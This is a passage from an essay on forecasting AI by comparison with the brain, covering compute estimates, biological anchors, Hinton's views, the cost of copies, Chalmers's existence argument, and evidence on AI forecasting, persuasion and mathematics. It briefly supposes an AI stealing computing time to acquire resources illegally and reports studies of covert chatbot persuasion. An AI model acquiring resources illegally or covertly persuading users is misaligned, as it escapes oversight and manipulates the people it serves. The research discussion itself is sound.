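Hardware is no longer scarce by these standards. *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026), a Chinese news report on supercomputers, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the world's AI computing capacity equals more than 15 million H100s. Each H100, an Nvidia chip, performs about 10¹⁵ of the low-precision operations AI uses per second. That is enough hardware for 15 million brains if Carlsmith's middle figure is right, or 150,000 if the top of his range is right.

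### From brain size to the cost of training

Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, instead tried to forecast AI from the cost of training. In her 2020 draft report, known as "biological anchors", she asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, meaning one whose many copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To answer this, she estimated how many operations the training would take, based on several ways of thinking about how the brain became so capable. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* sets out the report's structure.

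One way to estimate how much computation learning takes is to treat growing up as a training run. Cotra counted the operations a brain performs from birth to age 32, or about a billion seconds. At Carlsmith's estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, the total is about 10²⁴. She settled on a much higher figure, partly because engineered systems are usually less efficient than their natural counterparts.

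Another answer is to treat all of evolution as the training run. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their relatives were alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm, and added up all the computation their nervous systems had done since the first neurons evolved.

She gave most weight to a third approach, which assumes that the model will do as much computing as a brain does for each second's worth of material it handles. From this she estimated how many adjustable connections the model would have, based on existing neural networks, and then how much data it would need to set them. The amount of computing needed for training also depends on the "horizon", which is roughly how much a model has to do before anyone can tell whether a change has improved it. A prediction of the next word can be checked at once, but it might take a year to tell how well a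 model runs a company, so each lesson would take far more computing.

| Anchor | Operations needed for training (median) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| One human life to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Brain-sized network, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³² | 15% |
| Brain-sized network, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, long horizon (days to decades) | 10³⁷ | 20% |
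| Network with as many connections as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| All of evolution since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra then projected when developers could afford that much computation as chips became cheaper, budgets grew and training methods became more efficient. Her median date was about 2050, with an 8 per cent chance before 2030.

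The date now looks much too late. A February 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra expected "effective" computing, which counts better methods as well as more chips, to grow by a factor of 3.6 a year, but it grew by a factor of about 10.7. She was close on spending and on the price of chips. Her main error was about methods, which she expected to improve by about 30 per cent a year but which improved by about 200 per cent. She had based that estimate mostly on a single study of image recognition, and had said she spent the least time on this part of the forecast. When the analyst John Crox put the observed growth rates into an updated version of the model, the forecast moved to 2030.

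A simplified calculation shows why the growth rate mattered so much. The medium-horizon requirement of 3 × 10³⁴ is about 300 billion times the computing used to train GPT-3. Developers would reach it in 21 years if their effective computing grew by a factor of 3.6 a year, and in 11 years if it grew by a factor of 10.7. An error in the brain estimate matters less. If the true figure were 100 times higher, the training requirement would rise by a factor of up to 10,000, since a larger network also needs more data. At the faster growth rate, that would delay the result by about four years.

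This is reassuring if the brain estimates seem too uncertain to use, but it also means that the forecast got little of its precision from them, since they only set a very distant target. Cotra's growth rates have been tested since 2020, but her anchors can't be tested until somebody trains a transformative model and counts the operations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, distrusted the anchors from the start and expected researchers to find a new approach that would make the calculation irrelevant. So far they have mostly improved and enlarged the approach that Cotra had in mind, though Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was too late.

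### Hinton's change of mind

Cotra treated the brain as a learner that engineers would struggle to equal. Geoffrey Hinton, who helped develop the methods behind modern neural networks, also assumed for most of his career that the brain was better, and he expected networks to work better if they were made more like brains. In May 2023 he left Google to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said in interviews that he had changed his mind and now thought networks running on digital computers might already be a better form of intelligence than the brain.

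One of Hinton's reasons was how much knowledge language models store for their size. A human brain has about 100 trillion connections, while the largest language models of the time had perhaps a trillion. Yet GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, had far more general knowledge than any one person. Hinton inferred that the networks might learn in a better way than brains do. They use backpropagation, a procedure that works backwards from each mistake to calculate how much every connection contributed to it, then adjusts each connection slightly. Most neuroscientists doubt that the brain does anything quite like this.

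His other reason was that copies of a network can share what they learn. Developers can run thousands of identical copies and give each one different material to study. Each copy calculates how its connections should change, and the computers average these changes and apply them to every copy, so all of them benefit from what any one has read. People cannot do this because no two brains are wired the same way, so the strengths of one person's connections would be useless in another person's brain. A teacher has to put what she knows into sentences, and her students have to work out how to change their own brains so that they could have said the same thing. This is very slow, and whatever she has not passed on is lost when she dies.

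Moravec had already pointed out in 1998 that animals learn individually while robots can copy what another robot has learned, and that every customer's copy of a speech-recognition program is "born" fully educated. Bostrom had made a similar point about AI systems adopting each other's skills. Hinton described a more powerful process, in which many copies learn different things at the same time and combine the results. Developers already train large models this way. But they usually fix a model's connections before releasing it, so what one copy learns from a customer does not normally reach the others quickly.

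This comparison led Hinton to shorten his estimate of when machines would become more intelligent than people. He had thought it would take thirty to fifty years or more, but now said five to twenty, without much confidence. He also no longer saw a reason to expect machines to stay near our level for long, since a mind that can pool the experience of thousands of copies has an advantage that no amount of education can give a person. He could think of very few cases in which a less intelligent thing controls a more intelligent one.

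The comparison with the brain therefore matters a great deal in Hinton's argument, but he is worried by the advantages machines have over us rather than by their resemblance to us. His argument doesn't depend on estimates of the brain's operations per second. It would be weaker if networks were much worse learners than he believed, and there is some evidence that they are.

### Data and energy

Neural networks need far more material to learn from than people do. Cotra noted that a person reads three or four words a second. Someone who read at that speed for eight hours a day from birth to age 32 would finish about 1.2 billion words. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, which is nearly ten thousand times as much text.

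Hinton says that a model with fewer connections knows more than a person, but the model has also read thousands of times as much text. His argument does show that backpropagation is very good at packing a lot of information into few connections. The brain has an enormous number of connections and only a few decades to set them, and it may well be better than backpropagation at learning under those conditions.

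Hinton argued that a person who picks up a new card game in ten minutes draws on years of experience and a long evolutionary history. The fair comparison is therefore with a model that has already been trained, which can often pick up a new task from a few examples. Children also learn from what they see, hear and touch, so the number of words they read understates how much information they receive. These points narrow the gap in how much data people and models need to learn, but by an unknown amount, and nobody has shown that they close it.

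Musser reports a recent version of the objection from Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness. In September 2026, Bach said that a truly intelligent system should not have to read the whole internet, or use vast amounts of computing to answer the simplest question. Such a system, he said, would be "much more compact than us", would have read far less and would still learn and reason much better. No human could meet this standard.

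Bach is right that present models learn wastefully, but this does not limit how capable they become. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player after training on about five million games of Go, as Carlsmith notes. A person playing ten games a day would need nearly 1,400 years to play that many. AlphaGo Zero could generate as many games as it needed by playing itself. Inefficiency matters most where examples are scarce and computers cannot generate more of them, as with presidential elections.

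Computers are also less energy-efficient than the brain. A brain runs on about 20 watts. LineShine draws about 42.2 megawatts, according to TOP500, about the same as two million brains. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second, LineShine matches only about 2,200 brains, so it uses roughly 1,000 times as much energy for each operation. Across Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, the brain could be anywhere from 10 to 100,000 times as efficient as LineShine.

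The gap in energy efficiency between computers and brains is closing. LineShine performs about 270 times as many operations a second per watt as BlueGene/L did in 2005. Chips designed for AI are more efficient still, because they work with less precise numbers. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and uses up to 700 watts, or 35 times as much as a brain. At ten cents a kilowatt-hour, its electricity costs at most seven cents an hour, so the brain's greater efficiency, though impressive as engineering, would not protect many jobs.

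Hinton attributed both the high energy use of digital computers and their ability to share knowledge to the same design. A digital chip uses a lot of energy to make every operation come out exactly the same on every machine, which allows identical copies of a model to exist. The brain saves energy by using cells that all differ slightly, so its knowledge can't be copied directly into another brain.

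### Copies, speed and cost

Training a model takes far more computing than running it once, so a developer who has just finished training one owns enough hardware to run many copies of it. Suppose training takes 10²⁷ operations over 10⁷ seconds (nearly four months). The hardware must then perform 10²⁰ operations a second. If running one copy at human speed takes 10¹⁵ operations a second, Carlsmith's middle estimate for the brain, the same hardware can run 100,000 copies at once.

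The number of copies depends heavily on how much computing each one needs. Hardware that performs 10²⁰ operations a second could run only 1,000 copies if each needs 10¹⁷. But a language model can use fewer operations than a brain. A model with a trillion connections performs roughly two operations per connection for each token it produces. At ten tokens a second, which is faster than people talk, each copy would need 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, and the same hardware could run five million copies. Limits on memory and on how fast chips can exchange data would reduce all these numbers of copies.

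Copying also spreads the energy used in training across many models, since only the original has to be trained. On H100s working at full speed, the training run in this example would use nearly 200 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about 35,000 times as much energy as a brain uses in 32 years. Divided among 100,000 copies, that is about 1,900 kilowatt-hours each, compared with about 5,600 for a brain over the same 32 years.

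The developer could also run fewer copies and use some of the hardware to make them think faster. Bostrom pointed out that an AI with ordinary human abilities would think twice as fast on a computer twice as fast, and he called a much faster version a "weak superintelligence". Adding chips can speed up an AI only so much, because many calculations have to wait for the result of the one before.

A hundred thousand copies of a model are also less useful than a hundred thousand different people. The copies have all had the same training and are likely to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from another copy may not help much. This is also a safety problem, because a flaw in a widely copied model is present in every office that uses it, whereas one dishonest accountant is a problem in only one office. Nevertheless, a developer who trained one system that could do a skilled job would have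 a large workforce almost at once. If the job were AI research, the developer could use that workforce to build the next system, which is the starting point of the argument about an intelligence explosion.

Whether anyone would employ the copies depends on what they cost. Suppose the hardware in the example costs $2 billion a year to own and run. With 100,000 copies, each costs $20,000 a year, or a little over $2 an hour if it works day and night, which most employers in rich countries would find very cheap. With 1,000 equally capable copies, each costs $2 million a year, and hardly any employer would pay that for work a person could do.

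AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) distinguishes AI that can do what a person does at any cost from AI that can do it as cheaply as a person. People who talk about "human-level AI" often don't say which they mean. Grace's *At-least-human-level-at-human-cost AI* (2015) observes that the first could plausibly arrive years before the second, though people often imagine them arriving together. Two forecasters may therefore give different dates for human-level AI but agree completely about the technology. Some researchers avoid this problem by including cost in the definition. AI Impacts notes that the expert surveys of 2016 and 2022 asked when machines would do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers".

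The two meanings matter for different dangers. Only AI that is as cheap as people could replace workers across the economy, or speed up AI research by doing it in bulk through ordinary commercial channels. An AI that cost $10 billion a year to run would replace almost no workers, but a government might pay that much for a single copy if it could design a new kind of weapon. AI Impacts also says cost matters less for the risk that an AI would acquire resources illegally. An AI that could steal computing time would not need anyone to pay for it.

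## Whether the brain proves that machines can match or exceed it

Estimates of the brain's computing power help predict AI only if somebody can write software that does what the brain does. People often argue that this is possible because the brain is itself a physical object. It weighs about 1.4 kilograms and does all of a person's thinking, and it would be odd if only objects made of living cells could do that.

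In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers laid out this argument as premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. He gives two versions, one about copying the brain and one about repeating what evolution did.

### Copying a brain or repeating evolution

The first version relies on brain emulation, which means simulating what goes on inside a brain closely enough to reproduce its approximate patterns of behaviour:

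1. The human brain is a machine.
2. We will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If we emulate it, there will be human-level AI.
4. Therefore, unless something stops us, there will be human-level AI before long.

He uses "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, as the parts of a heart or a liver do. He bases the second premise on the claim that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as we like. The third premise is close to a definition, since a successful emulation behaves much as a person does. "Before long" means within centuries. The things that might stop us include a disaster, a loss of interest or a deliberate ban.

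According to the second version, evolution produced human-level intelligence without any miracle, foresight or understanding of what it was making. People have foresight and understanding, so they should be able to produce such intelligence too, and much faster.

Neither version helps much in predicting when machines will match the brain. Chalmers wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within thirty years, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. Emulation is still far off. In 2024 neuroscientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram leaves out much of what a simulation would need. Today's language models were not developed by emulating a brain. The emulation argument is best understood as showing that at least one route to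 human-level AI exists, even if no one ever takes it.

The evolution argument is weaker than it looks, because evolving intelligence may have needed an enormous amount of luck. Any species able to consider the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if it failed to evolve on a trillion others, so our existence is little evidence of how hard the process was. The emulation argument doesn't have this problem, because there are now eight billion human brains to copy, however unlikely their evolution was.

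### Objections to emulation

In 1961 the philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of the logician Kurt Gödel to argue against the first premise. Gödel had proved that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement that the rules cannot prove. Lucas argued that a human mathematician can see that the statement is true, so the mathematician cannot be a machine following those rules. But the mathematician can see that the statement is true only by knowing that the rules are consistent, and nobody knows that about a system as complicated as a brain. Turing had already answered a similar objection in 1950 by pointing out that people had asserted without proof that the human intellect has no such limits.

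The physicist Roger Penrose also argued from Gödel's theorem, and concluded that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that the brain would still be a mechanism, and engineers could in principle build an artificial device that used the same processes. This reply defends the possibility of AI in general, but not of AI on ordinary computers. If Penrose were right, a chip's operations per second would not measure how close it was to a brain.

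Anyone who rejects the first premise outright has to hold that a non-physical mind intervenes in the brain and that no machine could do the same. Chalmers is sympathetic to some views on which consciousness isn't physical, but he finds little evidence for this one. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, criticized the second premise. He argued in 1972 that skill does not consist of following rules. An experienced driver relies on a trained body and a lifetime of experience, and could not write instructions that would let a novice drive as well. This was a very good criticism of the AI of the time, because its programmers did write explicit instructions. But a brain that follows no explicit rules can still be a mechanism, such as a network of simple connected units. Modern neural networks are mechanisms of this kind, and nobody wrote the rules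 by which a language model produces a sentence. Dreyfus's point about the body still has some force, because an emulated brain would need a real or simulated body to use much of what it knew. Providing one would add to the work of emulation but not make it impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. In their view, people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, acting in surroundings that are "non-ergodic", which means roughly that past observations need not represent the future. This would be a serious problem for predicting what a particular person will do next year, but an emulation only has to behave as some person might. Meteorologists cannot predict whether it will rain in Leeds six weeks from now, but their models produce realistic weather. Landgrebe and Smith's conclusion requires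 the stronger claim that a model of a complex system cannot even behave as that system typically does, and weather models are a counterexample.

The most famous objection, John Searle's Chinese room, concerns the third premise. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook. People pass in questions written in Chinese, the man looks up which symbols to send back, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. The man still doesn't understand Chinese, so Searle concluded that running the right program is not enough for understanding. Ned Block made a related point in 1981 with an imaginary machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a vast table.

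Both thought experiments start from a system that performs as well as a person. A factory owner who replaced the staff with Searle's rooms would get the same work done, and a general would get the same battle plans, even if Searle is right that such rooms lack understanding. Chalmers therefore measures intelligence by behaviour alone for this argument, though he also thinks Searle is wrong about understanding. The objection has little bearing on whether machines can match us, but it matters a great deal to whether we have moral obligations to them.

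### The claim that learning is intractable

A different objection applies to AI trained on human data. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, say they "formally prove" that creating human-like or human-level cognition is computationally intractable, meaning that the time required grows so quickly with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large cases. The result would not apply to someone who copied a brain directly, because they would not have to work out its program from examples of behaviour. But nearly all current AI learns from examples, so the result would be very important if it held.

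The proof goes as follows:

1. An engineer can draw examples of situations, each paired with what a person did. The engineer wants a method that turns these into a program, below some maximum length, that chooses suitable behaviour noticeably more often than chance.
2. Computer scientists already know of an intractable puzzle about strings of ones and zeros, each of which carries a label. Either some short program predicts every label, or no short program does appreciably better than guessing. The task is to say which.
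3. The engineer's method would solve the puzzle. Feed it the labelled strings, and see whether the program it produces beats guessing.
4. Since no practical method solves the puzzle, the engineer's method cannot exist.

Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the mistake is in the third step. The engineer needed a method that works on human behaviour, but the proof applies it to arbitrary strings. Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For example, chess players make legal moves, and people's sentences mostly follow a grammar. A method could exploit that structure well and still fail at the puzzle. The proof rules out only a method that can learn any pattern, and computer scientists have known since the 1980s that no such method exists.

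Guerzhoy also shows that the proof's reasoning would lead to false conclusions. Applied to ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, instead of human behaviour, the same steps would show that no program can learn to classify the photographs, which programs have done well since 2012. They would even rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

None of this proves that human behaviour is learnable, and he doesn't say it does. But to repair the proof, someone would first have to define human-like behaviour mathematically, then show that it lacks the kind of structure a well-designed learner could use. The second step looks very difficult.

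### Is there much room above human level?

Even if the existence argument succeeds, it shows only that a machine could equal a person. Improving an emulation makes it a more accurate copy of a brain, not a more intelligent one. Chalmers compares this to sexual reproduction, which produces human-level intelligence but doesn't produce more intelligent children when done better. To build a machine more intelligent than a person, engineers need what he calls an extendible method, such as a learning algorithm that they can improve or run for longer.

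An emulation would still help, because its owners could study it, alter it or run it on faster hardware. But he treats speed and intelligence as separate. A brain running a thousand times faster would do a year's thinking in under nine hours, but it would have the same thoughts.

The main reason to expect that machines could far exceed the brain is that the brain's limits come from biology. A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis. Nerve signals travel at about 100 metres a second at best, while light in an optical fibre travels about two million times as fast. The brain also has to run on very little power, because our ancestors had to find the food to fuel it. A data centre has none of these restrictions, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best possible thinker were one that met them all. Bostrom adds that humans built a technological civilisation almost as soon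 as they were clever enough to, so we are more likely to be near the bottom of the range of intelligence that can build one than near the top.

These points suggest that better brains are possible, but they don't show that better brains would do better at everything. Any bright ten-year-old can play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could only draw against them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) think that people are also close to the limit of possible performance on some important tasks. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform people working with AI at forecasting or persuasion. This is plausible, because elections depend heavily on chance, which no amount of intelligence can foresee, and people have good reasons to resist persuasion.

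A reply, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, calls these predictions "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified". So far, the prediction about forecasting has held up better than the one about persuasion.

### Forecasting

The best comparisons come from Metaculus, a forecasting platform that gives professional forecasters and AI bots the same questions at the same time. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports how a team of the best bots has done against a team of professionals. A score of zero would mean they were level:

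| Season | Bots' score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.3 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.3 |

The summer gap is far too small to show that the professionals were better, but four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI with "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above them on questions taken from prediction platforms.

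But the superforecasters had last made predictions for the test in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical adjustment for differences between the sets of questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI is competing with a "frozen human baseline". Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the Forecasting Research Institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

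ForecastBench also offers some support for a ceiling. On questions from prediction platforms, entrants see the current market price, which is roughly the crowd's estimate of the probability. Dominus (2026), in *The copier line*, examined 527 forecasters and found that none reliably beat the price they were given. The superforecasters and Cassi's system came closest. But the price combines the knowledge of many traders, so a forecaster could fail to beat it and still be better than any one of them.

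Narayanan and Kapoor's ceiling would produce parity between bots and the best human forecasters, but we would also see parity briefly if bots were overtaking people. The next few seasons should show whether the bots stay level or pull ahead, since the change from spring to summer 2026 was too small to settle it. There are hints that they may pull ahead. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) notes that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup with 661 points to the best human's 621, and that bots held five of the top ten places. However, de Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, and a single leaderboard involves a lot of luck. For now, AI's clear contribution to forecasting is speed. A bot can answer thousands of questions in the time a professional takes to answer a few.

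### Persuasion

AI has become more persuasive than the best people tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 typed conversations. In three of the experiments, each person rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human persuader, and rated their agreement again. The team compared the change in these ratings with the change among people who had chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

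The human persuaders had good incentives and support. The best could win £1,000, and the debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. Later, 43 of them returned for coaching with a tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
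|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds to write each one, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the team then limited the AI to the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. It also made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, and false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones.

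This result is mostly about speed, and it doesn't show that the AI understood its listeners better than people do. The AI seems to have been no better than a good debater at choosing what to say in fifty words, but it could say six times as much. Humans can't train to match that advantage, because nobody can type 294 words in a second.

In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased donations by about 7 pence per person, and the AI by about 21 pence. This experiment had no slowed-down AI, so it doesn't show whether speed explains the difference.

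Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that their prediction was about persuading people to act against their own interests. Giving away a few pence to a good cause barely tests that, and changing your mind about a policy doesn't test it at all. They could also say that a canvasser who pasted in the AI's messages would do as well as the AI, which is true, but the canvasser would then contribute nothing except the pasting.

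The effects also faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

Persuading people in conversation is also different from influencing the public, because people first have to have the conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, it covertly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the subject came up naturally over eight weeks. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by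 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no vote, the shifts would be 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

Part of the explanation is that the subject didn't come up much. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the covert group had seen any mention of basic income, and even after the team added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot, 40 per cent never did. But even if all the covert effect came from the 60 per cent who did see a mention, it was only about 0.057 standard deviations for them, a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so a passing remark is also much less persuasive than an argument.

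The experiment by Velez and colleagues shows that a very persuasive machine can have little influence when its users want to talk about something else. That would be less of an obstacle for an AI trying to persuade one important official who had to talk to it anyway. The experiment does not show whether AI is more persuasive than people, because it did not compare the chatbot with a human propagandist.

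### Open problems in mathematics

Mathematics leaves much more room above human level, since chance plays no part in whether a theorem is true. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results on open problems, out of about 4,000 problems it had given to an unreleased model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that 63 per cent were full solutions and another 27 per cent solved special cases. Ninety of the results concerned problems on a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, which was compiled with AI. Nearly all the results came from a single AI agent given a single prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

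Speed alone is a poor explanation for these results, since only 21 per cent of them were counterexamples. We might expect a fast machine without great insight to find mostly counterexamples, because it can try candidates until one breaks the rule.

The results also took fairly little thinking. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate 1 to 20 million tokens for each one. Someone who thought in words at three words a second, eight hours a day, would get through that in about two weeks to eight months of working days. Mathematicians regularly spend longer than that on a hard problem, and many of them had worked on the famous ones. The comparison is crude because people don't do all their thinking in words, but it suggests that the model produced better ideas, not just faster ones. The model had also learned far more of the literature than any one person could, which is another difference in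 ability.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson credits the papers with new ideas. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), he expects mathematicians to do "all sorts of new things" with those ideas once they understand them.

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He worked with the company's Claude models. Speed probably mattered more here. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof runs to more than 250,000 pages. Reading it at thirty pages a day would take nearly 23 years. Because Alpöge took part, the proof is also an achievement of the kind of team Narayanan and Kapoor had in mind, a person working with AI.

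*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Djbinder, 2026) calls AI "superhuman at finding solutions to open mathematical problems". That is right, though the model failed on more than 90 per cent of the problems OpenAI gave it. People were evidently far below the limit of what a mind can do in mathematics, so any ceiling at human level must be specific to particular tasks rather than a general limit set by the brain.

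The proofs also bear on the argument of Landgrebe and Smith, who dismiss rising benchmark scores partly because models may have seen the answers in training. Nobody had the answers to these problems. Landgrebe and Smith can still object that mathematics is orderly compared with the open-ended world in which people live, but AI has also overtaken the best people tested at arguing with strangers about politics, which is much less orderly.

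## Whether human intelligence is general

AI's results in mathematics show that people were far below the limit at one important task. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, thinks people are bad at most possible tasks and don't notice because they never attempt them. If he is right, a machine that matched people would not have general intelligence, because people don't have it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks LeCun has mixed up two ideas.

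### The dispute of December 2025

In a February 2025 talk in Paris, quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun called human intelligence "quite specialized" and AGI therefore a misnomer. He went further that December on a podcast, The Information Bottleneck's *EP20* (2025). According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he said that "there is no such thing as general intelligence" and that our own generality is "simply an illusion".

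His main example was chess, which he said people play badly because they can't hold enough positions in memory to search through the possible moves. He also cited Moravec's paradox, that computers mastered calculus decades ago while robots still can't do what any cat can. In an earlier lecture, which Columbia Engineering reported, he said the illusion is so convincing because anyone who tries to list the problems that exist will list only those a person can imagine.

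Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent. But he wrote that a general system can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, and that brains and large AI models are both "approximate Turing Machines". He also found it amazing that people had invented chess at all, along with science and the Boeing 747, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk agreed with Hassabis.

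Both men had a stake in the answer. LeCun was leaving Meta to build a different kind of AI at his own company, and Hassabis co-founded DeepMind to build general intelligence. But they agreed about the models of the day. Fortune (2026) reported that at Davos a month later, both said those models had not reached human-level intelligence, and Hassabis called them "nowhere near" it.

### What a Turing machine can learn

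A Turing machine is an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program. People are general in this sense, because a person with enough paper and time can follow any program step by step. A laptop is too, if someone keeps adding storage, but few people would call a laptop with no software intelligent. Intelligence also involves working out which program to run, which is much harder than running it.

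Hassabis made the stronger claim that a general system can learn anything computable. Taken literally, this is impossible for any computer program. Suppose a program predicts the next digit in a sequence of ones and zeros. Someone with a copy of it can write a second program that computes each prediction and then outputs the opposite digit. The second program's output is a computable sequence, but the first program gets every digit wrong, however long it runs and however much memory it has. The same argument applies to a brain if a computer can emulate it.

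Hardly anyone will need to predict a sequence like that, so Hassabis could reasonably say he meant anything computable that is worth learning. But he and LeCun would then be disagreeing about which tasks are worth learning, and appealing to Turing machines wouldn't help settle that disagreement.

*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a colleague, 2026) gives a different answer. It argues that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, we can handle only a tiny fraction of possible tasks because our memory, time and attention are finite.

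This is true, but less damaging than it sounds. If a lamp is connected to ten switches, the switches have 1,024 possible settings, and there are about 10³⁰⁸ different rules for which settings turn the lamp on. For nearly all of these rules, the shortest description is little better than a list of 1,024 answers. A person, or anything else, could learn such a rule only by memorising the list, because there would be nothing to understand. If every possible task counts equally, patternless tasks like these vastly outnumber all the others.

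### A formula for universal intelligence

One solution is to count simple tasks for more. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, did this in an attempt to measure any agent, from a fly to a supercomputer, on a single scale. Their informal definition of intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

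- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses what to do next.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, including its rules for giving rewards.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never total more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
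- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ(π), the weighted total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Nearly everyone asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. Legg and Hutter give a more complicated formula that also fits these four numbers but produces 58 next. They think an intelligent agent should predict 10, so they give more weight to environments in which such predictions are correct.

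Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits. The first rewards the agent for pressing the left-hand button, the second for alternating between two buttons, and the third for winning at chess. (Real chess would need far more than 3 bits.) Three imaginary agents might score as follows:

| Agent | Left button (weight 1/2) | Alternating (weight 1/4) | Chess (weight 1/8) | Weighted total |
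|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Flexible learner | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.70 |

The chess program ranks last even though it plays perfectly. Similarly, Legg and Hutter say Deep Blue would score very low on their measure of intelligence because it can't exploit even trivial patterns outside chess.

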